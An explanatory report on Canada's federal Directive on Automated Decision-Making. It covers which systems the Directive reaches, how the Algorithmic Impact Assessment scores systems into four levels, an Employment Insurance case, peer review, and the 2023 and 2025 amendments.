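# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the federal government's use of AI

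## What the Directive is and which systems it covers

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets conditions for how Canadian federal departments use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, issued it in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the committee, administers it. Whether the Directive applies depends on what a department does with the software, so it can cover a simple list of if-then rules and not cover a sophisticated language model.

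For example, a woman in Manila might apply for a visa to visit her sister in Toronto. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, would have to decide whether she meets the conditions of the visa (her eligibility) and whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars her from the country (her admissibility). Before any officer opens her file, software might sort it as simple or complex, a step known as triage. An officer would still make the decision, but the sorting would affect how long she waits and how closely somebody reads her papers. If the software had learned from past files to treat applicants like her as doubtful, she and the officer might never notice.

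The Directive imposes duties on the department that runs such a tool. Before launch, IRCC would have to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. That level determines many of the required safeguards. The department also has to test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor results, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works.

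The obvious reasons for a government to use automated decision software are speed and consistency over a large volume of files. The reasons to have rules for it are partly legal. Canadian officials owe procedural fairness, meaning a fair process, to the people their decisions affect, and the law requires more of it as the stakes rise. An officer who refuses a visa because of a score that nobody can explain will have difficulty giving reasons for the refusal. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore aims to reduce risks to federal institutions as well as to clients (the people or businesses the decisions are about) and Canadian society.

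### Origin and legal status

The Secretariat drafted the Directive partly in public. Its background page, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still lists a "Draft 1.0" from 2018. An undated draft guidance document, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, is also still on a public website. It includes a duty for departments to test training data for unintended biases before launch, which later appeared in the official text in much the same words.

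Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board and Minister of Digital Government, launched the finished Directive on 4 March 2019, during a day of talks between public servants and industry. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's news release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), the government credits "open engagement with academia, industry and other governments" and describes its own process as unprecedented in government for its openness. The release, which quotes Philpott and the procurement minister, Carla Qualtrough, also promotes the Canadian AI industry. It advertises a new list of pre-qualified AI suppliers and cites $125 million for a national AI strategy and $950 million for a program of industrial "superclusters".

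The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. It is a Treasury Board instruction to departments, not a statute, so the Board can change it without a vote in Parliament. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), its authority comes from section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, the law on federal administration and finances, and from the Policy on Service and Digital, a broader Treasury Board policy. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program, a senior official, is normally responsible for ensuring that the program complies.

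The Directive also does not bind private companies, because it governs only the government's own use of AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated AI in the private sector, but Parliament never passed it. The Directive still affects companies indirectly. Ashley Casovan told the House of Commons industry committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that most departments buy their AI systems rather than develop them. A department that buys a proprietary system must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders review it. The Directive therefore affects suppliers through their contract terms. *Federal Government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, warned companies that license or sell such systems to the government to expect the Directive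 to affect them.

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new agency, Digital Transformation Canada, in September 2026, and it will take over selected functions from the Secretariat. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) quotes an official description of the agency, which doesn't specify whether those functions include responsibility for the Directive.

### The five tests

A system falls under the Directive only if it meets all five conditions explained in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025.

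The institution using the system must be a department as defined in the Financial Administration Act. The Act lists departments in three schedules, which together include about 97 federal institutions. IRCC is one of them, so the triage tool meets this requirement.

The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has significantly modified since. Significant modifications include upgrading the system's analytical capabilities and using it for a different client population or another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not count. If IRCC had built its tool in 2019 for applicants from one country and later extended it to the Philippines, the Directive would then apply to the tool.

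Retraining a model on new data is harder to classify. The guide exempts retraining that "does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning" of the system, but new data can change which applicants a model marks as complex without changing its capabilities. The guide also has a more general test, whether a change to scope or functionality could affect the decision. Retraining that changes which applicants are marked as complex should meet that test, but a department would have to check for such changes.

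The third condition is that the system is used in making an administrative decision. The Directive defines this as a decision by an authorized official, using powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Typical examples are granting a visa, approving a drug for sale, appointing someone to a public service job and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The person affected need not be Canadian or in Canada, and may be a federal employee. The 2021 text covered only external services, so it did not yet apply to a department's decisions about its own staff.

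A system can meet this condition at any point in the process, even if a human is also involved. The Directive covers full automation, where the system decides alone, and partial automation, where it only contributes. Under the Government of Canada guide, automation is partial when a system makes an intermediate determination and an officer makes the final one, or when it only generates a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees. Including partial automation is probably the most important choice about scope, because otherwise a department could avoid the Directive's requirements by having an officer sign off on a largely automated decision. Summaries belong in scope for the same reason as scores, since a summary that omits the Manila applicant's bank statements could lead to a refusal just as a low score could.

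The fourth test is whether the system assists or replaces human judgment. The Directive covers automated decision systems, which it defines as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Machine learning and generative AI qualify, but so do regression, robotic process automation and fixed rules. In the 2024 review, the Secretariat proposed deleting the definition of artificial intelligence from the Directive. This could be done without changing the scope, which never depended on that term.

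Whether the Directive covers simple software depends on where the software's rules came from. If experienced visa officers list ten signs of a complicated file and a programmer turns them into ten lines of code, the Directive covers the system because the code stands in for the officers' judgment. It does not cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations clearly set that age, since the program only carries out the law. Software that does arithmetic is also not covered.

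The last condition is that the system is in production, meaning it is in use and affects real clients. A pilot or beta test counts if its outputs feed into decisions about even a few clients. A prototype that runs on sample data in a laboratory does not count. The government says it excludes such prototypes to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging departments from exploring the technology. A department that intends to deploy a system later should still plan for compliance while it builds and tests.

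### Cases near the line

The guide has two lists of examples, one in scope and one out. Some of them make natural pairs.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Triage of applications by complexity, using machine-defined criteria | Triage by rules in legislation that need no judgment, such as age or province of residence |
| A summary of a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility | An AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
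| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that points clients to government web pages |
| Software that filters résumés to choose candidates for interview | An email spam filter |
| An estimate of the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | A cost calculation from published prices and formulas |

In the second and third rows, the technology could be identical on both sides. The same language model could summarize a newspaper story and then the Manila applicant's file, and only the second use would fall under the Directive. General-purpose AI assistants are therefore awkward for a department to manage, because an employee can bring a tool into scope by pasting in a different document. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to read the Directive together with a separate guide on generative AI before they adopt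 anything.

Some of the exclusions seem more open to question than others. Software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is excluded as clerical work, although a form that stalls at that stage can delay the applicant. Province of residence is listed among the examples of rules that need no judgment, but where someone lives is sometimes disputed, and software that weighed the evidence would presumably be covered. Under the guide, officials should consult their department's lawyers when it is unclear whether a decision is administrative.

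### What stays outside

The Directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and this is the largest gap in its coverage for everyday life. The government cites subsection 30(2) of the agency's founding statute as the legal ground for this exclusion, and a similar clause for excluding Invest in Canada Hub, which works to attract foreign investors. The guide gives no policy reason why a person facing a tax decision should have less protection than a person applying for a visa.

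The Directive does not apply to the Canadian Armed Forces because they do not meet the Financial Administration Act's definition of a department. It does apply to National Defence, their civilian counterpart, which meets that definition.

National security systems are exempt under the Policy on Service and Digital. The government says its approach to them is evolving, but it still wants departments that use them in administrative decisions to comply as far as they can. Its concern is disclosure, so a department may set aside a requirement if meeting it could reasonably be expected to injure national security, but should meet the rest, including bias testing. It may also be able to publish an AIA, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. All of this is advice, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether security agencies follow it.

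Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless they are significantly modified. The guide gives no reason for the date, which matches the original compliance deadline. The Directive also does not cover AI used outside administrative decisions because, according to the government, these uses do not directly affect clients' rights or interests. Privacy, security and information-management rules still apply to these uses, and the government suggests voluntary compliance for systems that support policy decisions. For example, a model that helped officials choose how many visitor visas to plan for could greatly affect applicants as a group without deciding any individual application.

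The Directive very probably no longer excludes the Agents of Parliament, watchdogs that report to Parliament rather than to a minister. The 2021 and 2023 texts excluded seven of their offices by name, including those of the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) recommended deleting the exclusion to extend protections and reduce risks to clients, institutions and society. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording without the list.

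The proposal appears to have gone through, ending the blanket exclusion of the agents. The best evidence is a change in the scope guide. The June 2024 edition (Government of Canada, 2024) still described the agents as excluded "in full or in part". The June 2025 edition, from the same month as the amended Directive, still names the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub but no longer mentions the agents. Both editions put the total at about 97 institutions, so the count does not help confirm the change. The proposed wording also keeps a general exclusion for bodies that another act, regulation or cabinet order exempts, so a particular office could still fall outside the Directive.

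A department within the Directive's scope can also ask to be excused from a particular requirement, but it must explain why it cannot comply. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request before it goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, which handles exceptions to the government's digital rules.

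## How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets a system's level

The department that wants to use a system answers the AIA's questions itself, so the impact level depends on both what the software does and how the department's staff see the project.

### Who completes it, and when

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to learn which safeguards to plan for, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers match the system as built. It then publishes the later version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, also requires the department to review, approve and update the published assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent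 reviews for systems at Level III or IV and those that affect many clients.

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, found that the Directive did not make clear at the time when a department had to release its AIA, and that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. The review recommended publishing the AIA before a system goes into production.

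The Secretariat recommends that a team complete the form, including people who know the service, the data and the system's design. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. Its privacy officials should review the AIA before publication, and its diversity specialists can help with the questions on bias. Approval is internal to the department, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is accountable for compliance.

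Secretariat staff maintain the tool and will help with the answers, but departments don't have to work with them. Kaye interviewed two of the officials responsible, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, in 2024 for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group (*How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). Deshaies said that IT departments had often run the early assessments, and suggested that technical experts with no background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to run them.

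### From 57 questions to 106

The government was working on the questionnaire before the Directive existed. In 2018 Noel Corriveau, a Justice Department lawyer on assignment at the Secretariat, proposed it as a workshop subject for NIPS, a large machine learning conference. Part of the motive was public distrust of AI. Corriveau's *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* cited an Ipsos poll in which only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as who can immigrate. Corriveau wanted to replace the usual text-heavy assessment with an electronic survey so that researchers and civil society could compare systems in a standard form.

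Corriveau wrote that scoring was "our greatest challenge". The team had developed two scoring systems and considered neither optimal. The version in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had around 57 questions and produced five scores, for impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. The current tool adds all the risk points into one total, which is easier to convert into a level but no longer distinguishes a system that could badly hurt people from one that only has complicated data.

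By 2019 the questionnaire had around 60 questions, according to the OECD OPSI's catalogue entry *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019). Version 0.10.0, released in March 2023, had around 80, and the Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gave a completion time of at least 35 minutes. Some of the added questions came out of the third review, in which Bitar and colleagues found that the Directive did not properly address whether a department had good reasons to automate, and proposed questions on the subject.

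The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, which cover safeguards. An earlier edition had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, with different maximum scores.

| Area | Earlier maximum | Current maximum | Current number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 | 10 |
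| System | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 | 20 |
| Data | 44 | 55 | 16 |
| **All risk areas** | **126** | **169** | **65** |
| Consultations | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 44 | 67 | 37 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **46** | **77** | **41** |

The biggest shift is toward the technology, with the system and algorithm areas together now supplying 32 of 169 risk points (19%), up from 6 of 126 (about 5%). Departments must now report, for instance, whether an algorithm keeps learning while in use and how it uses protected characteristics. This partly addresses an objection in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a paper on how developers should document AI, that the Canadian assessments covered a system's effects but neglected the technical choices that might cause them. As an example, the paper cited a completed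 AIA for a tool that reads employee reviews, which contained little discussion of why the tool might go wrong.

### How points become a level

The six risk areas add up to the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169. The two mitigation areas add up to the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the current score, and its percentage of 169 determines the system's level.

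| Level | Impact | Percentage band | Whole points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% | 0 to 42 |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% | 44 to 84 |
| III | High | 51% to 75% | 87 to 126 |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% | 129 to 169 |

Suppose a department builds software that recommends which farm grant applications to refuse, and its answers to the risk questions total 90 points. That is 53.3% of the possible 169, so the system is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the tool deducts 13.5 points from the risk score, leaving 76.5, or 45.3%, and the system drops to Level II.

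That single point changes the safeguards the department must provide. Bitar and colleagues, describing the Directive as it stood at the third review, listed a requirement that a human make the final decision among the duties that begin at Level III. The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is from 87 to 99, and from Level IV to Level III if it is from 129 to 149. With the deduction, a system would therefore need about nine-tenths of all the risk points to count as very high impact (Level IV).

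The published bands have small gaps between them. A score of 85 is 50.3%, which falls between Level II and Level III, and scores of 43, 86, 127 and 128 also fall into gaps. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage would place all five scores in a level, but neither the Secretariat's scoring instructions nor the introduction to the tool's public source code gives a rounding rule. The farm grant example's score is too far from the edge of a band for rounding to change its level. According to the code's introduction, each answer's label ends in its weight, so anyone reading the file can see that an answer labelled "item1-3" is worth three points.

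The Secretariat also states that carrying out the safeguards required at a level does not change that level. This is consistent with the deduction because only a new AIA can change the level, so safeguards cannot lower it until the team reports them in one. A team that scores its project at Level III during design could put strong safeguards in place, report them in the assessment before launch, and receive Level II for the same software. It would have to keep those safeguards running for its answers to stay true, but they need not be the ones that Level III would have required.

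### The Employment Insurance assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the scoring applied to a real system. The department runs Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, such as an employer's record of employment, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. This work had amounted to about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

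To reduce the backlog, the department used its own claims data to train a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. For each terminated or dormant claim, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the tasks where the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the rest. Staff check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and an officer recalculates the benefit for any of these claims if the claimant inquires.

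The system received a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and the tool placed it at Level I. The department used version 0.10.0, so the current maximum scores don't apply. The results don't list the maximums, but the numbers of questions on the project, algorithm, decision and impact match the edition with maximums of 126 for raw impact and 46 for mitigation. On that basis, the raw score was 23.8% and the mitigation score was 63%, which was too low for a deduction. Three more raw points would have raised the raw score to 26.2% and put the system at Level II.

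Of the 30 risk points, 18 came from questions about data. The department scored four points for using personal information, four for drawing on several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The questions about harm to rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment accounted for five points, because the department answered each with "little to no impact", which is worth one point.

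The answer on economic interests is the hardest to accept. In its explanation, the department described the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when it deserves a higher benefit rate. That claimant loses money. The sums may often be small, and claimants can ask for a recalculation. But they would first have to suspect a mistake, and at Level I the department had no duty to give notice that it was using the system.

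The department also reported that the model was 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit would stay the same. If this means 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are, one in ten is marked wrongly, and some of those claimants are owed money. If it means the model finds 90% of the truly unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many other claims it closes by mistake.

Other explanations are less detailed. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its answers on rights, equality and dignity, and how long the effects would last. It answered that the system makes no assessments requiring judgment or discretion, and that there were no trade-offs between clients and the program. It had not consulted anyone outside government.

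### Objections to self-scoring

A system can launch without anyone outside the department checking answers like these. The Secretariat can ask for documentary evidence, and publication lets outsiders object. Expert peer reviewers also examine the AIA and its supporting documents, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). But Level I systems, including the Employment Insurance system, are exempt from peer review. A department that scores its system too low can therefore avoid the check most likely to catch the error.

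Kaye grouped the AIA with tools from Dubai and Ghana that also produce a score from self-assessment. Kaye warned that such scores can create new risks when people misread them or make errors. Deshaies accepted that the published assessments vary in quality but said they had improved over five years. Hall said a wider mix of expertise had improved the immigration department's work. Both officials were describing their own program, and neither gave Kaye a measure of the improvement.

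Departments are instructed to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it can understate risk, because a team that has never studied whether its model is hard to explain would get fewer points than a team that found that it is. The assessment before launch should correct some of this if the department has learned the answers by then.

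The best evidence on how people use the form comes from a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). Johnson and Heidari gave 38 university students roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist, and had small teams complete one of three assessments, from Canada, the US government or Microsoft, for an imagined video chatbot. The Canadian form was version 0.10.0, which Employment and Social Development Canada also used. Several students could not work out how their answers had produced the score. One suggested letting users go back and see which other choices would lower it. This would help teams understand their risks, but dishonest teams could use it to manipulate the score.

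Students also lacked facts about the product that they needed to answer the questions. This was partly because the exercise gave them only a short description, but Johnson and Heidari expect real teams to have the same difficulty early in a project. If they are right, the rule on unknown answers lowers the score most in the design-stage AIA.

### Objections to adding up points

Even a department that answers every question accurately could get a misleading level, because the tool adds together points for very different things. The impact area, which covers rights, health, money and whether a decision can be undone, has a maximum of 52 points. A system with all 52 and none elsewhere would score 30.8% and be placed at Level II. No real system would look quite like that, since software that can do serious harm usually also handles personal information, which adds points. Still, the Secretariat's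 scoring rules don't raise the level because one answer is grave. A single severe harm adds only the points on its own questions, and low scores on data and technology can hold down the total.

Kaye reports that the Secretariat defends the weights by saying staff set the points for each question according to its significance relative to the others. The weights are therefore judgments, and some are debatable. For example, data has a higher maximum score than impact. One argument for this is that bad data can cause many kinds of harm, and a department can usually answer a question about data sources more reliably than one about dignity. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early criticism that the impact score leaves room for interpretation, while questions with factual answers leave less.

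Safeguard points raise a similar problem because they are interchangeable. Strong privacy measures can help lower the level of a system whose main danger is wrongful refusal. A department could earn the deduction with no points for consultation if it collected 62 of the 67 available for other measures. One student in Johnson and Heidari's study noticed that many of the Canadian mitigation questions covered only whether a procedure existed and didn't specify what it should contain. In the Employment Insurance assessment, the department received two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, although it had not made that information public.

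The 80% threshold stops a department from lowering its level with a few easy measures, but it also means departments get no credit for partial effort. A department with 30 mitigation points gets no reduction for adding 20 more, while at 61 points any one additional safeguard would cut its raw score by 15%.

Johnson and Heidari did find a benefit that has little to do with the score. After the exercise, students assigned machine learning experts more responsibility for addressing harm, by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The increase was largest (0.42) among students who used the Canadian form, perhaps because its mitigation section was the most detailed. These results are suggestive at most, because the study had 38 students and no significance tests.

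The same students had more trouble with a general-purpose chatbot than with a tool for screening job candidates, and those using the Canadian form were especially likely to complain of this. Several of the form's questions require the user to name the decision the system will support, so a department that buys one language model for many tasks can only answer them one task at a time.

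## What each level requires, how the rules changed and who checks

The required safeguards change most between Levels II and III. A Level II system may make decisions on its own, but at Level III a human must make the final decision. The deputy head, the senior public servant who runs the department, must also approve a Level III system before it operates. A Level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board.

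### Duties at every level

Some duties apply regardless of the score. Before launch, a department must set up tests of its data and model for unintended bias, and afterwards it must monitor the system's results on a schedule. It has to consult its lawyers from the concept stage, confirm that its data are relevant and accurate, document the system's decisions, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. It must also publish information on how well the system meets the program's objectives. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 edition of the AIA guidance still lists legal advice, testing, monitoring and recourse as baseline requirements.

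These duties leave departments a lot of discretion. The April 2023 text required them to develop "processes" for bias testing but did not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a difference is acceptable. One department could test for differences by age and sex, another by nationality, and both could report that they had complied.

### Duties that grow with the level

The table summarizes the main duties in the April 2023 text published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Amendments in June 2025 revised that text. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the federal government's standard check of how a project affects different groups, by gender and by factors such as age, race and disability.

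| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
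| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | Notice, plus published documentation on the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Plans for a system outage | None | None | Required | Required |

Guidance from after June 2025 gives the same numbers of peer reviewers and still calls for outage plans at Levels III and IV. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that sells digital services to governments, also lists human intervention as mandatory from Level III. Unlike the table, it has deputy ministers approving Level II systems as well. That is doubtful, because the Secretariat had proposed that assistant deputy ministers, who rank lower, approve systems at Levels I and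 II.

In the farm grant example, the drop to Level II would let the software refuse farmers without an officer reading their applications. At Level III an officer would have to make each decision, but the 2023 text set no minimum for scrutiny, so an officer who accepted every recommendation within seconds might still comply. A department would have to track how often its officers disagree with the software to find out whether they are using their own judgment.

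The explanation a client receives also depends on the level. For a Level I system, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. For a Level III or IV system, it must also explain each refusal of a benefit or service, and each regulatory action, to the person affected. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed specifying what this individual explanation should contain, including the main factors behind the system's output, details such as their weights, and how officers used the output. This would help a farmer more than a general description of the software, because a farmer who saw that the model had relied heavily on the wrong farm size would know what to contest.

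### What peer review involves

For Level II and above, peer review is the main outside check before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer begins by comparing the AIA answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If the evidence doesn't support the answers, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The reviewer then looks at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model, and writes a report that separates major issues from minor ones. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

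The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers have to disclose. It recommends choosing people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. It suggests allowing one to three months for a review.

A reviewer should have access to the model "where possible", but can work largely from documents, without reproducing the system's outputs. A reviewer who only reads a department's bias test can notice that it left out a group, but might not discover that the test itself was wrong.

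The reviewer also cannot veto a launch. The assistant deputy minister considers the review and the department's response before launch, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The guide only encourages departments to publish their response, so a department could reject a serious criticism and launch without publicly explaining why.

### The first three reviews

The 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat called for a review of the Directive every six months, but the Secretariat had completed only three by April 2023. The first, in 2020–21, strengthened the transparency and quality rules and clarified some requirements. The second, in 2021–22, produced guidelines on how to interpret them.

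The third review made the larger changes, which took effect on 25 April 2023. Catherine Luelo, then the government's Chief Information Officer, described them to departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The changes extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Departments now had to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. The changes also required a review every two years and allowed the Chief Information Officer to request extra ones.

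The 2021 text required departments to test the data for bias, and the 2023 text required them to test the underlying model too. A model can be unfair even when its data are accurate, for instance if it gives weight to postal codes that correlate closely with ethnicity.

New systems had until October 2023 to comply with the 2023 amendments. Existing systems had until April 2024 to meet the new rules on explanation, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus.

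### The fourth review and the 2025 text

The Secretariat published its proposals for the fourth review in November 2024 and ran a survey on them until 8 January 2025. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a presentation by the Secretariat's director for responsible data and AI, dates the resulting updates to June 2025. According to Button, systems that departments built or bought before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

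Much of what the Secretariat proposed appears to have been adopted. Later guidance confirms some of the outcomes below, and the rest are inferred from it.

| November 2024 proposal | Outcome in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Official approval of the AIA, including updates | Adopted |
| Publication of AIAs on the Open Government Portal specifically | Adopted |
| New AIA questions on human rights and disability | Adopted at least in part |
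| Signed summary of compliance, sent to the Secretariat | Very probably adopted |
| Log of complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides | Probably adopted |
| No more publishing in a journal as a substitute for peer review | Probably adopted |
| End of the duty to release source code | Probably adopted |
| End of the duty to plan for system outages | Probably dropped |
| Notice to clients at Level I | Unclear |
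| List of unacceptable uses, in other Treasury Board rules | Unclear |

The numbering of the amended Directive supports several of these judgments. The 2023 text had only one reporting duty, 6.5.1. The Secretariat proposed the compliance summary as 6.5.2, and its October 2025 guidance refers to a reporting requirement with that number. Adding the proposed log would have moved peer review from 6.3.5 to 6.3.6. Peer review is now at 6.3.7, so the final text probably has two new subsections before peer review, one of which is the log.

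By the same method, the outage duty appears to still be in the directive. There are still three subsections between Gender-based Analysis Plus and legal advice, as in 2023, and deleting the duty would have left two. The peer review guide also lists outage plans among the documents that reviewers should receive.

The compliance summary may be the most useful addition for oversight. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted the responsible assistant deputy minister to sign a statement of how the use of the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the Directive's requirements. This would give the Secretariat a named official to hold to account for each system. The Secretariat would also publish an annual summary of these statements. Under the proposed wording, however, the department would submit its statement before launch, when it could have test results but little evidence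 of how the system treats real clients.

The log would supply some of that evidence. If officers overrule a model in 30% of cases from one region and 5% elsewhere, something is probably wrong with the model or with the officers' instructions. The proposal required departments to use such findings to identify and correct problems. It did not require them to publish the log, so outsiders would still depend on what a department chose to report.

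The proposal to require notice at Level I would have made the department in the Employment Insurance example tell claimants about the model, which it had no duty to do. The Secretariat proposed this to strengthen transparency and accountability for all automated decision systems.

The 2023 text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, with exceptions for classified data and for anything exempt under access to information law. The Secretariat proposed deleting this requirement because other federal source code no longer had to be public. In the amended Directive, section 6.2.6, which used to contain the requirement, now covers access to proprietary systems, as in the Government of Canada's proposed wording. The peer review guide still mentions release of source code as evidence of transparency, which may be a leftover or a sign that some version of the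 requirement remains.

If the duty to publish code has gone, the loss is limited, because the duty never covered code that belonged to a supplier, and departments buy most of their AI systems. But where the government wrote the software's rules itself, published code would have let a researcher check exactly how the software sorted people.

### The proposed bans

The most ambitious proposal was to define uses of AI that the government should not allow at all. The examples included:

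- manipulating people in ways that harm them
- scoring people's social behaviour so as to limit their place in society
- inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- collecting faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- recognizing emotions
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone

Real-time biometric identification in public places was also on the list, with limited exceptions where the benefit outweighs the risk of harm.

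The Secretariat planned to put the bans in the Directive on Service and Digital, a separate set of rules on services and technology. The Policy on Service and Digital, which sits above that directive, would have required each automated decision system to have clear benefits for clients and society. An advantage of this arrangement is that the bans could cover uses that involve no administrative decision about a client, such as spreading deepfakes to influence public opinion.

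Some of the draft wording was very broad, such as the ban on AI that "could discriminate on protected grounds". That describes almost any model for hiring or benefits before testing, and many even after testing. Departments would have had to read it as a ban on unacceptable risk, but the draft did not define how much risk was unacceptable. In its survey, the Secretariat asked specifically for advice on the approach to bans, which suggests that it had not yet decided on one.

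The government has since amended both instruments that were meant to contain the bans. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital* describes the overall aim as clarifying that the rules apply equally to departments that provide internal services and those that serve the public. That aim has little to do with banning uses of AI, so it is not safe to assume that the list took effect.

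### A request for stricter safeguards

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, asked for considerably more than the Secretariat had proposed. Its submission, which it summarized in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AIGS Canada compared the safeguards it wanted with those in nuclear power and aviation.

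The amended rules partly address monitoring and oversight. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule, which can be yearly, and they probably have to record human overrides. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from the digital advertising trade body IAB Canada, lists ongoing monitoring for fairness, bias and human rights among the key elements of the June 2025 update.

There is no sign that the government accepted safety cases. The peer review guide's long list of documents for reviewers includes bias tests, risk strategies and security assessments, but not a safety case. The closest equivalent is the compliance summary, in which an official describes how the system meets a fixed set of rules. In a safety case, the department would have to identify the ways its system could cause serious harm and show why each is unlikely.

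Nuclear standards would be excessive for software that sorts farm grants. The request makes more sense for Level IV systems, where a wrong decision can have irreversible effects and the existing rules mainly add a second reviewer, more training and ministers' approval.

### Who enforces the rules

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. The 2023 text made the Chief Information Officer responsible for guidance, the AIA and working with other governments, but did not mention checking whether departments comply. The fourth review proposed adding that task, and the October 2025 guidance describes it as part of the office's job.

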